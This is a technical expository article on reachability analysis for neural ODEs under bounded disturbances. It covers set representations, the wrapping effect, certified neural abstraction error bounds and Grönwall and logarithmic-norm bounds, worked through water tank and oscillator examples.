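# Reachability analysis of neural ODEs with bounded disturbances

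## What a neural ODE is and what reachability analysis computes

A neural ODE is an ordinary differential equation x' = N(x) whose right-hand side N is a neural network. The network takes the current state x, a list of n numbers, and returns the rate of change of each. Reachability analysis starts from a set of possible initial states and computes a set that contains every state the equation can lead to, which an engineer can use to prove that the system avoids dangerous states. Several tools do this for x' = N(x), but if the network only approximates another system, the analysis must also account for the approximation error. If the network is wrong by at most ε at every state, then every trajectory of the original system is a trajectory of x' = N(x) + d(t), where the disturbance d(t) may take any value of size at most ε at each moment. Edwards, Giacobbe and Abate knew of no reachability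 method for neural ODEs with such a term in their 2023 paper *On the Trade-off Between Efficiency and Precision of Neural Abstraction*, so they had to rewrite their equations in forms that existing tools could handle.

### Neural ODEs and flow maps

*Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Chen, Rubanova and colleagues, 2018) introduced the model to deep learning. It builds on the residual network, in which each layer adds a correction f(a) to its input a. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) treats such a layer as one step of a simple numerical scheme for a differential equation. If L layers cover a time T, each layer is a step of length T/L, and as L grows the network approaches a continuous equation. Chen and colleagues replaced the layers with a network that defines the derivative, and used a numerical solver to compute the output.

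If N is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that some constant bounds how much its output changes per unit change in its input, then exactly one solution starts from each state u at time 0. The flow map Φ(t, u) gives that solution's state at time t. Φ almost never has a formula when N is a trained network, so a solver approximates it one starting point at a time.

For example, a network with a single linear layer can represent N(x₁, x₂) = (x₂, −x₁) exactly. The flow map of N after time t rotates the plane clockwise about the origin by t radians, so a full turn takes 2π (about 6.28) units of time.

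In *Reachability Analysis of a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues (2022) distinguish two uses of neural ODEs. A neural ODE can model a physical system or a time series, where the user chooses the time horizon and cares about every moment up to it. It can also replace a series of similar layers in a classifier, where the designer fixes the integration time before training, usually at 1, and only the final state passes to the next layer. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues call a network that combines ordinary layers with such blocks a general neural ODE, or GNODE. The disturbance d(t) mostly concerns models of physical systems, since a block inside a classifier normally doesn't model another system.

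### Reachable sets and what they prove

The reachable set at time t is the set of states Φ(t, u) for all u in the initial set. The reach tube over an interval [0, T] is the union of these sets for all t in the interval. Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel (2026) define both this way for neural ODEs in *TNODEV*. The definitions work because the initial state determines every later state.

With a disturbance, one starting point u leads to a set of states at time t, so no flow map of t and u alone describes them. *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis*, a survey by Althoff, Frehse and Girard (2021), gives the general definition for an equation x' = f(x, w), where w(t) can be any measurable signal that stays in a fixed set W of allowed disturbance values. The reachable set consists of all states that the system reaches from any of the initial states under any such signal. Setting W = {0} gives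 back the undisturbed case.

Exact reachable sets cannot be computed in general. For many kinds of system, no algorithm can decide whether a trajectory ever reaches a given state. Chen and Sankaranarayanan note in *Reachability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems* that this holds even for nonlinear equations without switching between modes. Tools therefore compute an over-approximation, a set that contains the true reachable set and possibly some extra states. A method is sound if the set it computes always contains every reachable state.

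A sound analysis can prove safety because the computed tube contains the true tube. Let B be the set of bad states. If the computed tube does not touch B, no trajectory enters B. If it does touch B, the result is inconclusive, because the overlap may include states on a real trajectory or consist entirely of extra states. Chen and Sankaranarayanan show both outcomes for two versions of an automatic insulin controller. For one version, the analysis proves that the patient's blood glucose stays below 260 mg/dl for 24 hours. For the other, it cannot establish the bound, so either the controller is bad or the tube may be too wide. Settling such a case requires tightening the tube, for instance by splitting the initial set into smaller pieces, or finding an actual trajectory that enters B.

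When the network stands in for another system, a proof that x' = N(x) + d is safe also shows that the original system is safe. But Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2023) point out in *Neural Abstractions* that even a genuine unsafe trajectory of the disturbed network does not show that the original is unsafe, because the disturbed network can behave in ways that the original cannot.

Simulation takes less computation than reachability analysis, but it can miss rare behaviour. Chen and Sankaranarayanan ran 5,000 random simulations of a small system that switches among four modes under a bounded disturbance, and only 6 ever reached one particular mode. They also mention more realistic systems in which nearly 100 million random simulations missed a violation that a more exhaustive search found quite easily.

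An implementation of a sound algorithm can still have bugs. Qian and Platzer (2026), in *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability*, built a checker that verifies reachability computations by formal proof, and in the process found soundness bugs in two existing implementations.

### How a computer stores a set

A tool has to describe infinitely many states with finitely many numbers, and the choice of description determines how much larger the computed set is than the true reachable set. For example, the initial set could be a square with side 0.1 and centre (1, 0), which the rotation above turns by 45 degrees.

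An interval, or box, stores a lower and an upper bound for each coordinate. This takes little computation, but the sides of a box are always parallel to the axes. The turned square stands on one corner, so the smallest box around it has side 0.141 and twice the square's area.

A zonotope consists of a centre c and generator vectors g₁, …, g_h, and contains every point c + β₁g₁ + … + β_h g_h with each β between −1 and 1. The initial square has centre (1, 0) and generators (0.05, 0) and (0, 0.05). A linear map can be applied to the centre and each generator separately without approximation error, so the turned square is also a zonotope, with generators of about (0.035, −0.035) and (0.035, 0.035).

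Star sets keep the centre and generators but allow any system of linear inequalities on the coefficients, as in the definition Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) use in *NNV3*. Adding the constraint β₁ + β₂ ≤ 0 to the square cuts it along a diagonal and leaves a triangle. No zonotope can represent a triangle, because zonotopes, unlike star sets, must be symmetric about their centre, as *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) notes.

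All three are convex (star sets at least in the form used here), but nonlinear equations can bend a convex set into a non-convex one. *Covers for Initial Value Problem* (2026) gives the classical example x₁' = 0, x₂' = x₁², starting from the segment −1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 with x₂ = 0. At time 1 the segment has become an arc of the parabola x₂ = x₁². Any convex set that encloses the arc must also contain the point (0, 1), even if the tool solves the equations exactly. That point is about 0.62 from the arc, measured by the larger of the two coordinate differences.

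A Taylor model can follow such a curve. It consists of a polynomial in the initial state and time, and an interval that bounds the polynomial's error. For the parabola, the polynomial (z, tz²) is exact and the error interval is zero. Usually the polynomial is only approximate, and the tool must prove that the error interval is wide enough. Qian and Platzer take the one-dimensional equation x' = x² with initial states z between 1 and 5/4, up to time 1/8. They guess the polynomial z + z²t with error interval [−1/8, 1/8]. Then they insert every function within that band into the integral form of the equation, x(t) = z + ∫x(s)² ds, and show that the result differs from the polynomial by between −3/64 and 21/256. This range lies inside the guessed interval, so a fixed-point theorem guarantees that the true solution lies in the band.

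### The wrapping effect

A single loose enclosure adds limited error, but the error can accumulate when a tool uses the enclosure from one step as the starting set for the next, because the tool then carries the excess states forward and encloses them again. This is called the wrapping effect. According to *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* (2022), the computed set may grow exponentially while the true set stays small.

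A rotating square isolates this error because the true set never changes size. If the tool turns a square box by an angle θ and replaces it with the smallest upright box that contains it, the side grows by a factor of |cos θ| + |sin θ|, which is √2 for 45 degrees. After eight such steps, a full turn, the true square is back where it began with side 0.1, but *Covers for Initial Value Problem* calculates that the computed square has side 0.1 × (√2)⁸ = 1.6. Smaller steps usually reduce numerical error, but here they increase it. As the step length goes to zero, the growth factor over a full turn approaches e^(2π), or about 535.

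Solvers can avoid this problem by tracking the set's orientation. *Covers for Initial Value Problem* encloses the rotating square with many small boxes to a fixed accuracy. If the underlying solver fits a new box at each step, the number of boxes needed grows with time. With a Lohner-type solver, which carries a tilted frame along with the set, 85 boxes suffice at each of nine moments around the circle. For Taylor models, *TERA* (2026) uses shrink wrapping, a technique of Berz and Makino that absorbs the error interval into the polynomial part.

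Zonotopes can be rotated without loss, but they still suffer from wrapping. A tool adds an error term to a zonotope by appending the error's generators to the zonotope's list, so the list grows with every step and eventually has to be shortened. *RAZeR* (Krsmanović, Ladner and Finkbeiner, 2026) describes the common method, which is to put an upright box around the surplus generators, and this causes wrapping again. A bounded disturbance adds another error term at every step, so it indirectly reduces precision as well as making more states reachable.

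### Four kinds of uncertainty

"Uncertainty" has several meanings in this literature, and a tool that handles one may be useless for another. The rotating system shows how different these meanings are.

An unknown initial state is the easiest kind of uncertainty to handle. The system starts somewhere in the square, and its starting point determines the rest of its trajectory. Every tool in this field is built for this case. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026), which covers learned neural ODEs, uses the potentially misleading term "disturbance radius" for the size of the ball of possible initial states, not the size of a signal that acts over time.

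An unknown constant parameter, such as a rounded network weight, has one fixed value throughout a run, and the user knows only its range. Tumlin and colleagues treat each weight as lying in an interval, and put the error from storing weights in 8 bits at 0.2% of a layer's weight range. A standard trick for differential equations is to add the parameter p to the state with the equation p' = 0. This makes the parameter another unknown initial value, so a tool that doesn't support disturbances can handle it, although the state then has more dimensions.

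Suppose an unknown constant disturbance of size at most 0.01 acts on the rotating system. The state's displacement from its undisturbed path peaks at no more than 0.02 after half a turn, then shrinks back to zero during the second half.

A disturbance that may change at every moment can move the state much further than a constant one. It can rotate with the state and always push outwards, so the displacement after time t is 0.01t. This reaches 0.063 after one full turn and keeps growing, even though the bound on the disturbance is the same. The p' = 0 trick fails here because no finite list of starting values can encode an arbitrary signal. Abstraction error has to be treated as a time-varying disturbance because the gap between the network and the original system depends on the state, so it varies along the trajectory, and the user knows only its maximum.

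Random noise has a probability distribution, so the natural question is how likely the system is to reach a bad state. *On the Verification of Neural ODEs with Stochastic Guarantees* (Gruenbacher, Hasani and colleagues, 2020) lists earlier work that assigns distributions to model parameters, jumps between modes, or the initial state. If the noise has a hard bound, one can ignore its distribution and treat it as a disturbance, which is sound but pessimistic. Treating a bounded disturbance as random noise is not sound, because a disturbance such as abstraction error has no distribution and may always point in the worst direction.

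The method of Gruenbacher and colleagues uses random sampling, but the neural ODE it analyses is deterministic. The algorithm draws initial states at random from the surface of a ball, follows them through the flow map, and searches for the one that ends up farthest from the centre. It returns an ellipsoid that contains the reachable set with a confidence the user chooses, such as 99%. The result can be wrong because the sample may miss the worst initial state. More samples raise the confidence, but the result still applies only to x' = N(x), which has no disturbance term. Edwards and colleagues left GoTube, the successor to this method, out of their comparison partly because it does not account for the disturbance. They also left out NNV, whose guarantees involve no sampling, because it does not account for the disturbance either.

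In the rotating square example, every state the undisturbed system can reach after a full turn lies within 0.071 of (1, 0). With a disturbance of size 0.01, the system can be 0.134 away from that point.

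## Where abstraction error comes from and how it is certified

An engineer who wants to analyse a system x' = f(x) can replace f with a neural network N and add a disturbance d to account for the difference, which gives x' = N(x) + d. This helps when f contains a term such as √x, whose slope is infinite at 0, because many tools rely on derivatives. It also helps when f is itself a large network that a smaller one can replace. Many replacement networks are built from ReLU units, which output max(x, 0). A ReLU network is linear on each of finitely many regions, and linear equations are much easier to analyse than nonlinear ones.

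The abstraction error is the difference f(x) − N(x). *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes two ways to account for such errors. One is to analyse the approximate model alone and make the safety requirement stricter, for example by enlarging the set of bad states. The other, which neural abstractions use, is to add the error to the model as non-determinism and leave the requirement unchanged.

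### The definition and why it is sound

Abate and colleagues start from a system x' = f(x) + d whose own disturbance has size at most δ, which may be zero. Let X be the region of states that matter for the analysis. The network N is a neural abstraction of the system with error bound ε if

‖f(x) − N(x)‖ ≤ ε − δ for every x in X.

The abstract system is then x' = N(x) + d with ‖d‖ ≤ ε. The condition has ε − δ on the right because the new disturbance d must cover both the original disturbance and the network's error. If the original disturbance is at most 0.01 and the network's error is at most 0.05, then ε must be at least 0.06.

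The soundness proof takes a few lines. Take any trajectory x(t) of the original system that stays in X. At each moment its rate of change is f(x(t)) + d(t), where d(t) has size at most δ. Let e(t) be the gap between this rate and the network's output:

e(t) = x'(t) − N(x(t)) = [f(x(t)) − N(x(t))] + d(t).

The bracket has size at most ε − δ, so by the triangle inequality e(t) has size at most ε. Since x'(t) = N(x(t)) + e(t), the original trajectory is also a trajectory of the abstract system with disturbance e(t).

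Safety therefore carries over from the abstract system to the original, though unsafety does not.

The proof uses no Lipschitz constant, so f may have infinite slope. The bound must hold at every state in X, and the proof covers a trajectory only while the trajectory stays in X.

### A water tank worked by hand

One of the benchmarks of Abate and colleagues is a tank with a constant inflow and an outflow that depends on the water pressure. Its level obeys x' = 1.5 − √x. For levels between 0 and 2, a small network approximates the right-hand side:

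N(x) = 1.4116 − 1.4142x + 0.9428·ReLU(x − 0.5).

The graph of N consists of two straight lines that meet at x = 0.5. Between 0 and 0.5, the error f(x) − N(x) equals 0.0884 − √x + 1.4142x. This function is convex, so its maximum lies at an end of the interval and its minimum where the slope is zero, at x = 0.125. The error is 0.0884 at both ends and −0.0884 at the minimum. Between 0.5 and 2, N(x) equals 0.9402 − 0.4714x, and the error falls from 0.0884 to 0.0295 at x = 1.125, then rises back to 0.0884 at x = 2. The error's absolute value therefore never exceeds 0.0884 on [0, 2]. Since the tank has no disturbance of its own, N with ε = 0.0884 is a neural abstraction of it on that interval.

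Leaving out the disturbance can lead to a false proof. Suppose the tank starts empty and a level of 2 is unsafe. Integrating the original equation shows that the level reaches 2 after 5.76 units of time. But N(x) is zero at x = 1.994, so the solution of x' = N(x) levels off just below 2, and a tool that analysed only the network would wrongly prove that the tank never reaches the unsafe level.

The abstract level reaches 2 at time 5.17 when the disturbance is held at its upper limit of 0.0884, and no other disturbance gets it there sooner. The abstract system is therefore safe up to time 5, which proves that the real tank is too. If the time horizon is extended to 5.5, the abstract system is unsafe, although the real tank is still safe.

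### Finding a network and proving its bound

The hand proof works because the tank has one variable and its error has a simple shape. For other systems, Abate and colleagues use counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, which alternates between training a network and checking it.

The training step samples states from X and uses gradient descent to reduce the network's total error at those states. The checking step then looks for any state in X where ‖f(x) − N(x)‖ > ε − δ. It uses an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that determines whether any values of the variables satisfy a logical formula. Abate and colleagues chose dReal, which accepts sines, exponentials and other nonlinear functions. If the solver finds a violating state, the loop adds that state and nearby points to the samples and trains again. For the hand-built tank network with ε = 0.08, the violating state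 could be x = 0.125. If the solver proves that no such state exists, the bound holds on all of X, not just at the samples.

The user can fix ε in advance. Otherwise the loop sets it somewhat above the largest error at any sample, which makes the check more likely to succeed.

Checking usually takes most of the time. It took 194 of the 215 seconds that Abate and colleagues needed to abstract and verify a two-variable jet engine model, and 177 of the 219 seconds for a three-variable steam governor.

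An older way to build such an abstraction is to divide X into a regular mesh of triangles (or their higher-dimensional counterparts) and interpolate f linearly on each. For the jet engine, Abate and colleagues calculated an error bound of 1.33 for a mesh of 8 pieces, while networks with 9 regions on average had a mean certified bound of 0.11. With 128 mesh pieces the bound fell to 0.083, compared with 0.058 for networks with about 61 regions. Part of the gap may arise because the mesh bound comes from a general formula based on second derivatives, whereas the solver checks the actual error. Abate and colleagues acknowledge that a fine enough mesh would have a smaller error than the networks, but it would have too many pieces for the reachability tool they used.

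Trained networks still have errors far above the best possible. On the water tank with levels from 0 to 2, Edwards and colleagues ran the loop ten times with ReLU networks of 12 neurons. The resulting networks had six to eight regions and certified errors of 0.08 to 0.10. The hand-built network has an error of 0.0884 with two regions. Moving its kink from 0.5 to 2/9 and adjusting the lines to match lowers the error to 0.059, and seven optimally placed straight pieces would lower it to 0.0063.

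The method probably explains much of this shortfall. Gradient descent reduces the average error over the samples, but ε depends on the worst state. For the tank, the steep part of √x near 0 is a small share of the range. The loop also stops once the solver accepts a bound, even if a better network exists.

*Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of loop, but its network represents the reachable set itself. The solver bounds how far the network is from satisfying the partial differential equation that defines that set. The resulting error bound is not a disturbance in the dynamics.

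### Separate bounds for separate regions

A single ε has to bound the error at the worst state in X, even if the network is much more accurate elsewhere. Edwards and colleagues therefore added a refinement step. Once the solver has certified the global bound, they estimate a smaller bound for each linear region of the network from the samples inside it, and have the solver search that region for a violation. If the solver finds one, the region keeps the global bound, so the step cannot make the abstraction unsound.

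They tested this on a two-variable system whose equations contain a cube root. For ReLU networks, the mean error bound across regions fell from 0.14 to 0.07, while the average certification time rose only from 14.5 to 16.5 seconds. The subsequent reachability computation succeeded in six of ten runs instead of three. The averages include only successful runs, so they don't cover exactly the same networks.

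For the hand-built tank network, this step would not help, because the error reaches 0.0884 in both regions. But the error is always positive between 0.5 and 2, so adding 0.0589 to the output in that region alone would centre the error around zero and cut the local bound to 0.0295. The right-hand side would then jump at x = 0.5. A ReLU network cannot represent this jump, but a hybrid automaton can, because it has a separate equation for each region.

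Edwards and colleagues used local bounds to handle systems of up to six variables, though the abstractions became coarse. For a six-variable version of the water tank, the global bounds on the six coordinates added up to 1.30, averaging about 0.22 each, in a system where no variable changes faster than 1 per unit of time. Certification took between 17 and 1,619 seconds, and three more experiments on this system hit the overall time limit of 1,800 seconds.

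### Faster certification with local linear models

An SMT solver such as dReal must handle the nonlinear formula for f and the whole network at once. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by replacing f with linear bounds on small boxes.

On a box with centre c, they write f as its tangent at c plus a remainder:

f(x) = f(c) + J(c)(x − c) + r, with r in R,

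where J(c) is the matrix of partial derivatives and R is a box that provably contains every possible remainder. If M bounds the second derivatives of one component of f, then the remainder in that component is at most ½M‖x − c‖². Halving a box in every direction thus cuts this bound by a factor of four. The problem is now to compare a ReLU network with linear functions, which verification tools for neural networks can do. Mathiesen and colleagues use one called Marabou.

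If Marabou proves that the network stays within ε of both the upper and the lower linear bound, the box is certified. If Marabou returns a possible violation, the algorithm computes the true error at that state. An error above ε is a real counterexample. Otherwise the linear bounds were too loose, and the algorithm splits the box in two and tries again. It also splits any box where the remainder range is wider than ε, without calling Marabou. It chooses the direction of each split mainly by how much each variable contributes to the remainder. It treats each component of f separately, so the remainder never forces a split for a linear component.

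The water tank shows why box sizes vary. For the hand-built network with ε = 0.09, consider first the box [0.5, 1.5]. The tangent at its centre is 1 − 0.5x, and f lies above it by at most 0.043. The network stays within 0.09 of both the tangent and the tangent shifted up by 0.043, so the box passes without being split. On [0, 0.5], the tangent at the centre is 1.25 − x, and f lies 0.25 above it at x = 0. The remainder range is wider than ε, so the algorithm splits this box.

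Mathiesen and colleagues compared their method with dReal on networks with three hidden layers of 64 neurons, far larger than those in the earlier work. Both had to prove the same bound, and dReal had a one-hour time limit.

| System | Input variables | ε | Mathiesen and colleagues | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 1 | 0.007 | 0.56 s | 459 s |
| Nonlinear oscillator | 1 | 0.165 | 0.35 s | 235 s |
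| Jet engine | 2 | 0.012 | 19 s | over 1 hour |
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 0.25 | 49 s | over 1 hour |
| Steam governor | 3 | 0.06 | 69 s | over 1 hour |
| Low-thrust spacecraft | 7 | not listed | 95 s | over 1 hour |

The larger network's error bound is also almost 14 times smaller than that of a 12-neuron network for the tank, which needed ε = 0.097. These tank figures are for levels from 0.1 to 10, which excludes the infinite slope at 0, so they aren't directly comparable with the errors on [0, 2].

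The spacecraft result is weaker evidence of scaling than "seven dimensions" suggests. Five of the seven variables are states and two are control inputs. The appendix gives ε for every other system in the comparison but not for this one, so the bound may be loose and therefore easier to prove.

Certifying larger networks can still take a very long time. In another experiment, Mathiesen and colleagues trained a network with about 4.2 million parameters on the Lorenz system, a chaotic model with three variables, and then trained a network with about 67,000 parameters to imitate it. Proving that the two networks differ by at most 0.6 took 89 hours and more than 3.5 million boxes. Since the large network has no second derivatives, they obtained its linear bounds with CROWN, a method that passes bounds backwards through a network layer by layer. The proof only bounds the small network's error relative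 to the large one. Bounding its error relative to the Lorenz equations would require adding a certified error bound for the large network.

A third experiment shows why a low training loss cannot replace certification. A network that predicted 50 future states of a two-variable system had a mean squared error of only 0.002 on validation data. With ε = 0.1, the method certified 99.03% of the domain but also found two starting states near a corner where the predictions were off by more than ε. A partial certificate like this can still be useful for reachability analysis because the soundness proof works for any region X where the bound holds, but the analysis must then show that trajectories stay in the certified part.

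### When there is no formula for the original

All of these checks require a formula for f, or at least guaranteed bounds on it. If an engineer has only measurements, samples alone cannot certify the error, however many there are. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove this for discrete-time systems in *Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch*. The true system can differ from the model by any amount between samples without changing any measurement. A method that is sound for every system consistent with the data must therefore return either no answer or an unbounded set.

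The engineer therefore has to supply extra information, such as a Lipschitz constant L for the error. The error at any state is then at most the error at a nearby sample plus L times the distance to that sample. Measurements can show that a proposed L is too small, if the errors at two samples differ by more than L times the distance between them, but they cannot confirm that it is large enough.

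For the hand-built tank network, L = 0.71 is valid on levels from 0.1 to 2. Measuring the error exactly every 0.02 takes 96 samples and leaves no level more than 0.01 from a sample. The largest measured error is 0.0884, so the guaranteed bound is 0.0884 + 0.71 × 0.01 = 0.0955. A six-dimensional grid with 96 points along each axis would need nearly 800 billion samples. The approach fails at level 0 because the error has infinite slope there, so no L exists.

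Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, use Lipschitz constants and the coverage of the training data to certify a network that replaces a controller rather than the system's dynamics. The original controller solves an optimisation problem at every step, which takes too long on small devices. They first choose ε and design the controller to tolerate input errors of that size, then train a network that provably stays within ε of it. If a unit change in the input changes the next state by at most K, the network's error acts on the state as a disturbance of size at most Kε. They demonstrate the method on a simulated chemical reactor with four state variables.

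### The 2023 statement about GoTube and NNV

A certified bound helps only if a reachability tool can account for it. Edwards and colleagues left GoTube and NNV out of their 2023 comparison, saying that the tools "cannot perform reachability analysis on neural abstractions". They instead used Flow\*, a general tool for nonlinear differential equations, in an experiment that replaced a larger neural ODE with small networks. They reported no test of GoTube or NNV on an abstraction and called for future work to extend neural ODE tools to neural abstractions.

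The statement applies to two tools in 2023, and NNV has had a new version since. It also does not specify whether the limitation comes from the software or the underlying method. A program may have no input for d even though its method could handle one. GoTube relies on the flow map, which a disturbed system lacks, whereas a tool that propagates a whole set in small steps might only need to enlarge the set at each step. Each tool therefore has to be checked separately to see whether the statement still holds and how hard the limitation would be to remove.

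## How a bounded disturbance enlarges the reachable set

With a certified error bound ε, the system to analyse is x' = N(x) + d(t) with ‖d(t)‖ ≤ ε. At a state x, the rate of change can be any vector within ε of N(x), so one can also write the system as

x' ∈ N(x) + B,

where B is the ball of all vectors of size at most ε. This is a differential inclusion, a differential equation whose right-hand side is a set of permitted rates instead of a single rate. Kapela and Zgliczynski (2007), in *A Lohner-type algorithm for control systems and ordinary differential inclusions*, turn such an inclusion back into an ordinary equation with an unknown signal d(t). The signal may jump, so a solution only has to satisfy the equation at almost every moment. If N is Lipschitz, each initial state and each signal together determine one trajectory, so the reachable set is a union over all initial states and all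 signals.

Kapela and Zgliczynski warn that trying only constant disturbances misses reachable states, and their counterexample is a harmonic oscillator like the one worked out below. Constant disturbances are simpler to handle because they add just n unknown numbers, whereas no finite list of numbers can describe an arbitrary signal.

### The exact set for linear dynamics

If the network is linear, the system is x' = Ax + d for some matrix A, and its solution from an initial state u is

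x(t) = e^(At) u + ∫₀ᵗ e^(A(t−s)) d(s) ds.

The matrix e^(At) carries a state forward by time t. The first term depends only on the initial state and the second only on the disturbance. The reachable set is therefore

R(t) = e^(At) X₀ ⊕ ∫₀ᵗ e^(A(t−s)) W ds,

where X₀ is the initial set and W is the set of allowed disturbance values. The symbol ⊕ stands for the Minkowski sum, which adds every point of one set to every point of the other. The integral contains the result of every way of choosing d(s) from W at each moment. *Reachability Analysis of Large Linear Systems with Uncertain Inputs* (2017) computes the two parts separately and then combines them.

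For the rotating square, W is a disc of radius 0.01. Rotating a disc about its centre leaves it unchanged, so the integral is a disc of radius 0.01t, which matches the largest displacement found earlier.

If the disturbance d is constant, it can be taken outside the integral, so the integral has far fewer possible values than when d varies over time. *Guarantees for Real Robotic Systems* (2021) proves that for linear systems, assuming a constant d gives an inner approximation, a set that lies inside the true reachable set. A method that makes this assumption is therefore not sound, because it can miss reachable states.

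To find how far R(t) extends in some direction, one can choose, at each moment, the disturbance value that pushes the state farthest in that direction by time t. Such a value always exists on the boundary of W. *The Curious Case of Integrator Reach Sets, Part I* (2021) notes that replacing W with its closed convex hull does not change a linear system's reachable set. So for such a system, a disturbance that can only switch between −ε and ε reaches as far as one that can take every value in between, if it switches at the right times.

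Nonlinear networks generally have no such formula, because the effect of a disturbance at any given moment depends on the path the state takes afterwards. But one can still bound how far the disturbance moves a trajectory.

### Bounding the distance from the undisturbed trajectory

Let x(t) be a disturbed trajectory, z(t) the undisturbed trajectory from the same initial state, and r(t) the distance between them. If N has Lipschitz constant L, then N(x) and N(z) differ by at most Lr. The disturbance adds at most ε, so r' ≤ Lr + ε. Since r starts at zero, it can never exceed the solution of r' = Lr + ε, which gives

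r(t) ≤ ε(e^(Lt) − 1)/L.

This is a form of Grönwall's inequality. Because L is positive, the bound grows exponentially even if N pulls neighbouring trajectories together. A Lipschitz constant limits how much N differs between two states, and this limit is the same whether the difference brings the states closer or drives them apart.

The logarithmic norm does make this distinction. For a matrix A it is

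μ(A) = lim (‖I + hA‖ − 1)/h as h shrinks to zero from above.

Over a short time h, the equation x' = Ax multiplies the gap between two trajectories by roughly I + hA, so the gap's length grows by a factor of at most about 1 + hμ(A), where μ(A) is the logarithmic norm of A. Germund Dahlquist introduced the logarithmic norm in a 1958 thesis to bound the errors of numerical solutions (Söderlind, *The logarithmic norm. History and modern theory*, 2006). For the Euclidean norm, μ(A) is the largest eigenvalue of (A + Aᵀ)/2. It is never larger than ‖A‖ and can be negative (*What Is the Logarithmic Norm?*, 2022).

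For a nonlinear network, N(x) − N(z) equals A(x − z), where A is the average of N's Jacobian (its matrix of partial derivatives) along the line from z to x. If μ is an upper bound on the logarithmic norm of the Jacobian everywhere on these lines, it also bounds the logarithmic norm of the average. The distance then satisfies r' ≤ μr + ε, and therefore

r(t) ≤ ε(e^(μt) − 1)/μ.

Kapela and Zgliczynski prove a more general version that adds e^(μt) r(0) when the two trajectories start at different states.

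If μ is negative, the distance never exceeds ε/|μ|. If μ is zero, the bound is εt. If μ is positive, the bound grows exponentially. With ε = 0.01 and t = 10, the bound is 0.01 for μ = −1, 0.1 for μ = 0 and 220 for μ = 1.

In some systems, the deviation does grow exponentially. Starting from 0, the system x' = x + d with d held at ε reaches exactly ε(e^t − 1) at time t, so no sharper analysis can give a smaller bound. Only a shorter time horizon or a more accurate network can reduce it, and greater accuracy gains little time, because halving ε extends the time for which the bound stays below a given limit by at most (ln 2)/μ, or 0.69 for μ = 1.

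In the hand-built water tank network, the slope of N is −1.4142 below level 0.5 and −0.4714 above it, so L = 1.4142 and μ = −0.4714. With ε = 0.0884, the Lipschitz bound after 5 units of time is 74, although the tank's levels range only from 0 to 2. The logarithmic-norm bound at the same time is 0.17, and it stays below 0.19 at all times.

### An oscillator that starts at rest

A mass on a spring, with position x and velocity y, obeys x' = y, y' = −x + d when a force d acts on it. Without the force, this is the rotating system again, with period 2π. Suppose the mass starts at rest at the origin and |d| ≤ ε.

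A constant force moves the centre of rotation to (d, 0), so it moves the state by at most 2ε, as with the rotating square. The state returns to the origin once per period.

A force that switches sign every half period moves the state much further. With d = ε, the state reaches (2ε, 0) after half a period. Switching to d = −ε moves the centre to (−ε, 0), 3ε from the state, and the next half turn takes the state to (−4ε, 0). After another switch, the centre is 5ε away and the state moves to (6ε, 0). Each half period adds 2ε, so after ten half periods, at time 10π, the state is 20ε from the origin. Different switching times can push the state equally far in any other direction, but no signal can push it further by that time, so the exact reachable set is a disc of radius 20ε.

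Under any constant disturbance, the state is back at the origin at that same moment, after five full turns. A tool that tested only constant disturbances would therefore compute a reachable set of a single point. The counterexample in Kapela and Zgliczynski uses the smooth force ε sin t, which also pushes in time with the oscillation but less strongly.

| Disturbance or bound | Distance from the origin at time 10π |
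|---|---|
| Any constant disturbance | 0 |
| d = ε sin t | 15.7ε |
| Sign switched every half period (the true maximum) | 20ε |
| Logarithmic-norm bound, μ = 0 | 31.4ε |
| Lipschitz bound, L = 1 | 4.4 × 10¹³ ε |

The logarithmic-norm bound is too large by a factor of π/2 because it allows disturbances in every direction, while this force only changes the velocity. The Lipschitz bound is too loose to be useful, since even for ε = 10⁻⁹ it only guarantees that the state stays within 44,000 of the origin.

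Holding the disturbance at its upper limit was enough to find the water tank's highest level because the tank has only one variable. Trajectories on a line cannot overtake each other without meeting, so a smaller disturbance never gives a higher level. With two or more variables, a disturbance that increases one variable now may decrease it later.

### Choosing the norm

The value μ = 0 for the oscillator depends on using the Euclidean norm. In the maximum norm, where a vector's size is its largest coordinate in absolute value, μ is 1, and the bound is as loose as the Lipschitz bound. This matters in practice because Mathiesen and colleagues certify ε in the maximum norm. An error of up to ε in each of n coordinates can have a Euclidean length of ε√n, so the user must multiply ε by √n before combining it with a Euclidean μ. For two variables this factor is 1.41, which is far better than exponential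 growth.

Weighting the coordinates can also change the sign of μ. Consider the system x₁' = −x₁ + 10x₂, x₂' = −x₂. Without a disturbance, it always converges to the origin, but its Euclidean μ is 4. If distances in x₂ are weighted ten times as much, μ falls to −0.5. A disturbance of size ε can then be as large as 10ε in the weighted norm, so the bound is 10ε/0.5 = 20ε for all time. The true maximum is a little over 10ε.

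Maidens and Arcak (2015), in *Reachability Analysis of Nonlinear Systems Using Matrix Measures*, choose new norm weights at each time step to keep the volume of the computed set small. This takes much more computation. For an undisturbed two-variable electronic oscillator, their calculation took 158 seconds with the Euclidean norm and 7,979 seconds with changing weights.

### Widening a tube after the fact

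These bounds give a simple way to account for the disturbance with a tool that has no input for d. The user runs the tool on x' = N(x), calculates r(t), and widens the computed set at each time t by r(t) in every direction, by taking its Minkowski sum with a ball of radius r(t). The result is sound because the tool's set contains every undisturbed trajectory, and each disturbed trajectory stays within r(t) of the undisturbed one from the same initial state.

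For the tank network starting empty, the undisturbed level at time 5 is 1.816. Adding r(5) = 0.170 gives 1.986, which is below the unsafe level of 2. The level and the bound both increase with time, so this proves that the tank is safe up to time 5. The widened tube first reaches 2 at time 5.16, just before the worst disturbance brings the level to 2 at time 5.17. With the Lipschitz bound, the tube would reach 2 at time 1.85.

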